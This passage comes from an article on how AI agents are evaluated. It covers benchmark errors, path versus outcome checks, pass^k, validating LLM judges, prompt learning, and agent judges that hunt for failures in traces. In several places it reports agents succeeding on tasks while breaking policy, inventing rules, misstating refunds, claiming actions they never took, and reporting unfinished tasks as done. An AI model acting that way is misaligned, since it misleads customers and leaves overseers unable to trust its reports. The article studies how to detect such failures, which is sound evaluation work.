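After Anthropic corrected this and several other problems in the airline test, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while the score of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 70% to 77.4%. The faulty test had hidden most of the difference between them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, an older version of the test, because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong expected answers.

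Anthropic and Arize are closer in practice than their advice suggests. One of Anthropic's sample tests, for a refund, requires the agent to call three named tools, in any order, and finish within ten turns. An agent that confirmed the refund by some other means would fail. Arize's trajectory judge can work without a reference path. Anthropic's warning applies most directly to the wish Dhinakaran expressed in her talk for an agent to execute "the same set of steps" each time.

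### What outcomes leave out

Cost is one reason to look at the path anyway, and broken rules are another. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested how often agents reach the right result improperly. They ran three models on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, four times per task. For each run that the benchmark counted as a success, a GPT-5 judge read the whole transcript and checked six things:

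- whether the agent's actions followed the company's policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it had done what it said it had done
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the user's wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-5 did best. The checks also changed the ranking. On the shop tasks, the benchmark counted 68% of Mistral-Large-3's runs as successes and 61% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's, but only 16% of Mistral's runs also passed every check, compared with 27% of Kimi's.

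Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had failed and confirmed the judge's verdict in about 94–95% of them for each model. They did not report a similar check for violations the judge had missed. They also counted every violation equally, so misdescribing a rule disqualified a run just as issuing a forbidden refund did.

This is good evidence for reading transcripts, but much weaker evidence for checking the order of tool calls. In the airline tasks, forbidden actions made up only 24–35% of the violations. Many of the rest were false statements to the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrong refund amount, which an agent could make even if it called every tool in the approved order. Newer models may also break fewer rules. Rabanser and colleagues tested models released up to mid-2026 and found markedly fewer violations in the most recent ones.

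Path checks also help engineers find the causes of failures, which was the reason Dhinakaran gave in 2024 for grading the router. For the same purpose, Mullen and Gunderman recommend small tests that each check one behaviour, such as whether a coding agent runs the tests before it declares a job finished.

The case for path checks is probably strongest for live traffic. A test designer can decide in advance what the database should contain at the end, but nobody has done this for a request a customer has just made. Anthropic lists this lack of known answers as a weakness of monitoring live systems. An engineer can still detect a repeated call, a refund without an identity check, or a message promising a cancellation that the agent never carried out. These checks can find some wrong answers, but they can't establish that an answer was right.

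### Measuring consistency without fixing the path

An agent can take a different route each time and still be dependable if it always succeeds. A measure called pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Another measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which is about 98% for the same agent over three attempts. Anthropic recommends pass@k when one success is enough, such as when a developer can pick the best of several solutions, and pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time.

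The calculation has to be done task by task. If an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds half the time at the others, its overall success rate is also 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at the shop tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded four times out of four on about 39% of them. It actually did so on 58%, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

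Unlike convergence, pass^k doesn't reward an agent for being consistently wrong or penalise it for finding a new route. But it needs a reliable test of success, so any mistakes in the expected outcomes carry over to the score. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes that passed all six of their checks, GPT-5's pass^4 on the shop tasks fell from 58% to 24%. Pass^k also requires repeated attempts at the same task, which are rare in live traffic.

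Developers who care about the path can measure how much it varies without declaring one path correct. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and compared how often each kind of action occurred and in what order. If an agent searches, reads and then writes in one run, but reads, searches and then writes in another, the two runs score a perfect 1 for frequency and 0.33 for order. Agents scored substantially higher for frequency, so they tended to choose the same kinds of action but vary the order. Rabanser and colleagues consider a repeatable path valuable when someone has to audit the process, but suggest that developers may leave consistency of path out of the score for open-ended creative work.

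## Checking the judges, and using agents as judges (2025 to 2026)

Many of the scores engineers rely on come from LLM judges, which also make mistakes. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, Dhinakaran warned that an eval can fail because the judge marked a good answer as wrong.

Such mistakes add up quickly when most answers are good. Suppose an agent gets 100 of 1,000 requests wrong, and its judge catches 80% of the bad answers but also flags 10% of the good ones. The judge flags 170 answers, 90 of which are good, so an engineer who tried to fix them all would waste more than half the effort.

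### Two loops

Dhinakaran recommends running two loops at once. One improves the agent:

1. Run evals on recorded requests and collect the failures.
2. Annotate or correct the failed outputs.
3. Use these examples to revise the agent's prompt, then run the evals again.

The other improves the judge:

1. Check the judge's verdicts and find the ones it got wrong.
2. Build a golden dataset of cases with labels the team trusts, and keep refining it.
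3. Revise the judge's prompt until its verdicts match those labels more closely.

She did not say how many verdicts to check, or how often a judge must agree with people before a team can rely on it.

### Reading traces before writing judges

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a course on evals and answer common questions about them in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*. They advise developers to start without a judge or a detailed rubric. Instead, they suggest that someone who understands the users read at least 30 traces and write free-form notes on anything that went wrong. Noting the first failure in each trace is usually enough, since later ones may follow from it. The developer then groups the notes by type of failure and counts how many fall under each.

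An agent should suggest further failures only after the reader has finished those 30 traces, because earlier suggestions could bias the reader. A person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The review covers about 100 traces, or more if new kinds of failure keep appearing.

Husain and Shankar delay writing the rubric because of "criteria drift", their term for how people change their idea of a good answer as they read. For example, a support agent might pass refund requests to a human, as company policy requires, and the developer may notice how much this frustrates customers only after reading several conversations.

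They reserve LLM judges for failures that remain after the developer has fixed the prompt and that code can't detect. For each such failure, an expert labels 100 to 200 examples. The developer can put 10–20% of these in the judge's prompt and uses another 40–45% to refine the judge. The developer keeps the remaining 40–45% for a single final test, because a judge revised many times may fit the examples used to refine it and do badly on new ones.

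Even this much labelling gives only a rough estimate. If the final test contains 40 failures and the judge catches 36, its recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%.

Dhinakaran agrees with Husain and Shankar on checking judges against trusted labels, preferring labels to numeric scores, and learning from real traces. They differ on the order of work. Her loops begin with evals already running, such as those for tool choice, arguments and conversation quality. Husain and Shankar want developers to find out how their own application fails before choosing what to measure. They call the generic metrics that most platforms promote "counter-productive", but accept them as a way to find traces worth reading.

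Arize supplies ready-made judges, so the criticism applies to it. A ready-made check for malformed tool calls is a reasonable start because almost any agent can make them, but it won't detect that customers hate the refund process. In the Copilot router case, Arize's own engineers sorted failed requests to learn which skills were missing, much as Husain and Shankar advise.

### When the test itself is broken

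A team can check its agent and its judge and still overlook a fault in the harness, the software that runs the agent and the test. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. He tested a newer model on an AI data analyst's tasks, and the model beat its predecessor by nine points.

Buleandra read the transcripts before sending the result to Anthropic's research team. The newer model habitually added LIMIT clauses to cap the number of rows its SQL queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. Arize doesn't say what the defect was or how many points of improvement remained.

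Better labels for the judge might not have exposed this problem. If the harness made the older model's queries fail, a judge could have marked those failures correctly and the engineer could still have misidentified their cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the same agent with a controlled change to the harness or environment to see whether it still fails.

### Prompt learning

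Dhinakaran also uses judges' explanations to write an agent's instructions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Prompt Learning* (Dhinakaran, 2025) compares this method to giving a student an exam mark along with comments that explain what to study next.

Her team tried this on two coding agents, Claude Code and Cline. Both read a file of standing instructions, which started empty. The tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems reported in Python projects. For Cline, the team used 150 of the problems for training and 150 for testing, as described in Arize's *Optimizing Coding Agent Rules (./clinerules) for Improved Accuracy*.

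Cline wrote a patch (a set of code changes) for each training problem, and unit tests showed whether it worked. GPT-5 then compared the patch with the correct one and explained why it passed or failed. Another model call used these explanations and Cline's existing instructions to write rules meant to help with other problems too. The final set usually had 20 to 50 rules, such as fixing root causes rather than symptoms. The underlying model didn't change.

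GPT-5 had an easier task here than most judges because it received the test result and the correct patch, and a judge of live requests usually has neither.

Dhinakaran showed these results in the talk:

| Agent and model | Solved before | Solved after | Were the test problems held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 45.19% | Yes |
| Cline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 36% | Apparently not |
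| Cline, apparently GPT-4.1 | 18.67% | 34% | Not stated in the talk |

She said the rules came from 150 training examples, but didn't say whether the final scores came from the same examples. For Cline with Sonnet 4.5, Arize reported a gain of 6 points on the training problems, which matches the talk, but only 0.67 points on the held-out problems, or one extra problem out of 150. Arize's explanation is that Sonnet was already near the ceiling for coding agents, but this is hard to accept when the agent left about 70% of the problems unsolved. The gain of about 15 points was for GPT-4.1, according to Arize's *Cline Rules*.

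The Claude Code result is better evidence. Arize wrote the rules from problems in six projects and tested them on problems from six others. The percentages fit a rise from 54 to 61 solved problems out of 135, so the gain is real but small, and repeating the experiment could easily give a different number. Arize also ran the test problems after every round and continued until the score levelled off. If it used that score to pick the final rules, the test problems influenced the choice, which Husain and Shankar's method prevents by keeping a final set untouched.

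In a separate test, Arize trained on older problems from a single project, Django, tested on newer ones, and measured a gain of 10.87 points. Rules about one project's conventions should help most within that project, and many developers work on the same code every day.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reported that the company had been "overconstraining" Claude Code through its system prompt and instruction files. Some requests contained conflicting instructions, such as to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments. A team that learns rules for one model should therefore test whether the next model still needs them.

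### From LLM judges to agent judges

By 2026 Dhinakaran no longer thought code checks and LLM judges were enough. In *The Future of Evals*, Dhinakaran (2026) explained that Alyx, Arize's assistant, could by then search huge numbers of traces and built a new interface for each interaction. Arize's fixed-rubric judges missed some of Alyx's failures, including loops, forgotten context and, according to her slide, false completion, in which an agent reports an unfinished task as done.

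Dhinakaran's solution was to add an agent judge. An agent judge investigates the traces and decides what to look at next instead of answering a fixed question, so it can examine each path differently. She still wants code to check what it can, and LLM judges to look for problems such as invented facts. She uses agent judges for faulty trajectories and for faults in the harness around the model.

Loops are a weak example of what only an agent can find, because once an engineer knows that they occur, a few lines of code can count repeated calls at almost no cost. A better argument for agent judges is that they might notice failures nobody had thought to check for. Husain and Shankar have a person look for such failures by reading 30 traces. An agent can read far more, but it may lack knowledge of what the users need.

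Arize's agent judge, Signal, reads new traces on a schedule and groups related failures into ranked issues. According to Arize's *From Signal to PR*, each issue contains evidence, a likely cause and a proposed fix. If a business customer connects its code, an agent can also open a pull request, which is a proposed code change for an engineer to review. Arize says the team must still run experiments to find out whether a fix helped. VentureBeat reported that LangChain's LangSmith Engine also reads traces and drafts fixes for a person to approve.

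Dhinakaran said that Signal had found subtle failures in Arize's own work, including repeated tool calls and inefficient paths. She gave no figures for the share of real problems it finds or the share of its reports that are false alarms.

A writer for Mind the Product, a publication for product managers, tested Signal on a deliberately broken agent. The agent's web search never returned usable data in 30 runs, yet 22 of the 30 calls had the status "OK". Signal had no description of what the agent was supposed to do, but it opened three issues that covered four of the six planted kinds of failure.

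Its explanations were less reliable. In one case, a search tool returned nothing and the next step accepted the empty result, but the headline described the tool as returning valid data that the next step rejected. Signal offers to turn each issue into an eval, so an engineer who trusted that headline would have created a test for a fault that didn't exist.

The writer also faulted Signal for tracing the problem to the agent's document collection rather than the code that searched it. That criticism seems unfair, because the collection covered topics like cafeteria hours and bike storage and contained no answers to the questions. The test also can't measure how often Signal raises false alarms, since every run contained a broken search.

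### How well models find errors in traces

Researchers have measured this ability on larger sets of traces. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains failed runs by teams of agents. Each run is labelled with the agent and step that caused the failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists the three ways the benchmark's creators asked a model to find that step: show it the whole record at once, show it one step at a time, or have it repeatedly halve the section to search. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the labelled step.

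Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared the published results with simple rules that always name the same position and read nothing:

| Method | Algorithm-generated agent systems | Hand-crafted agent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best published result since | 52% | 28% |
| Best fixed-position rule | 16% (first step) | 12% (last step) |

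The original result for hand-crafted systems was worse than always naming the last step. Later methods clearly beat the fixed rules, but the best of them still misses the labelled step in about half of the easier runs.

When an engineer asks a judge which step caused a failure, there may be no right answer, because some failures can't be traced to a single step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In only 11% did they find a step after which the agent could no longer reach its goal. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible. The share of failures with such a step varies widely, reaching 87% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecom tasks.

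*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by labelling every error in a trace. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces of agents researching questions or fixing software. The traces are in OpenInference, Arize's format. Given whole traces, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the place and the type of an error only 11% of the time.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, used TRAIL to test Sauron, an agent judge from the data company Scale AI. Sauron searches a trace for relevant passages and proposes claims about them. A separate check compares each claim with its source before the claim can support a verdict. The table gives the share of labelled errors each judge found, with research traces first and software traces second:

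| Judge | Correct step | Correct step and type | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% / 21% | 22% / 4% | $405 |
| Sauron, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% / 43% | 44% / 10% | $841 |
| Sauron, GPT-5.6 Terra | 77% / 57% | 40% / 7% | $202 |

With the same model, the agent judge correctly identified the step and type of about twice as many errors as a single reading did, at about twice the cost. With the cheaper Terra model, it still beat a single reading by Sol, at half the cost. This supports Dhinakaran's case for agent judges, but even the best judge on software traces misses nine in ten errors by that measure.

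Judging one step at a time can also help, even without an agent judge. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, tested a system from Deepchecks, another company that sells evaluation tools. When GPT-5.4 read whole research traces, 29% of the steps it flagged carried an error label. Inside the Deepchecks system, which grades each step separately and adds some checks on the whole trace, the figure was 82%. These are shares of flagged steps, while Scale AI's figures are shares of labelled errors, so comparing them doesn't show which system is better. Grading steps also helped in *trajectory-judge* (2026), where judges that did so caught all the wrong-tool faults, while a judge that saw only outcomes caught 34%.

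Part of the difficulty comes from TRAIL's labels. Madvil and colleagues found that annotators attributed malformed tool calls sometimes to the model that wrote them and sometimes to the tool that received them. Some error types also overlap, so a judge can find a real error and still get no credit for it.

Agent judges do much better when told what to look for. Sanayei and colleagues also had judges check 2,586 specific requirements in a personal assistant's work, such as whether it consulted a certain bank account before reporting a total. They scored each judge by F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. Sauron scored 0.96. An older agent judge scored 0.52, below the 0.65 of an LLM judge that read only the assistant's final response, so letting a judge investigate doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

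Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of the requirements. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the requirement rather than what the evidence showed. Most often, Sauron failed the assistant over the requirement's literal wording or a single clause when people considered the requirement met.
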